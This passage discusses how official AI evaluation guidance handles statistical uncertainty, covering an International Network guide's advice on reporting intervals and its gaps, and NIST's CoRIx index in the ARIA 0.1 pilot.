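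The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, is clearer about intervals. It says evaluators should report "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", and it gives worst-case statistics as an example of a measure suited to risk assessment. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, including how to compare an interval with a danger threshold. It also excludes tests of safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, although many of the smallest and noisiest tests of dangerous capabilities are agent tests.

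Official guidance on carrying these errors into an index is less developed. NIST used its own index, CoRIx, in a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1. NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the parts still under development, and it plans to explore giving the indicators different weights.
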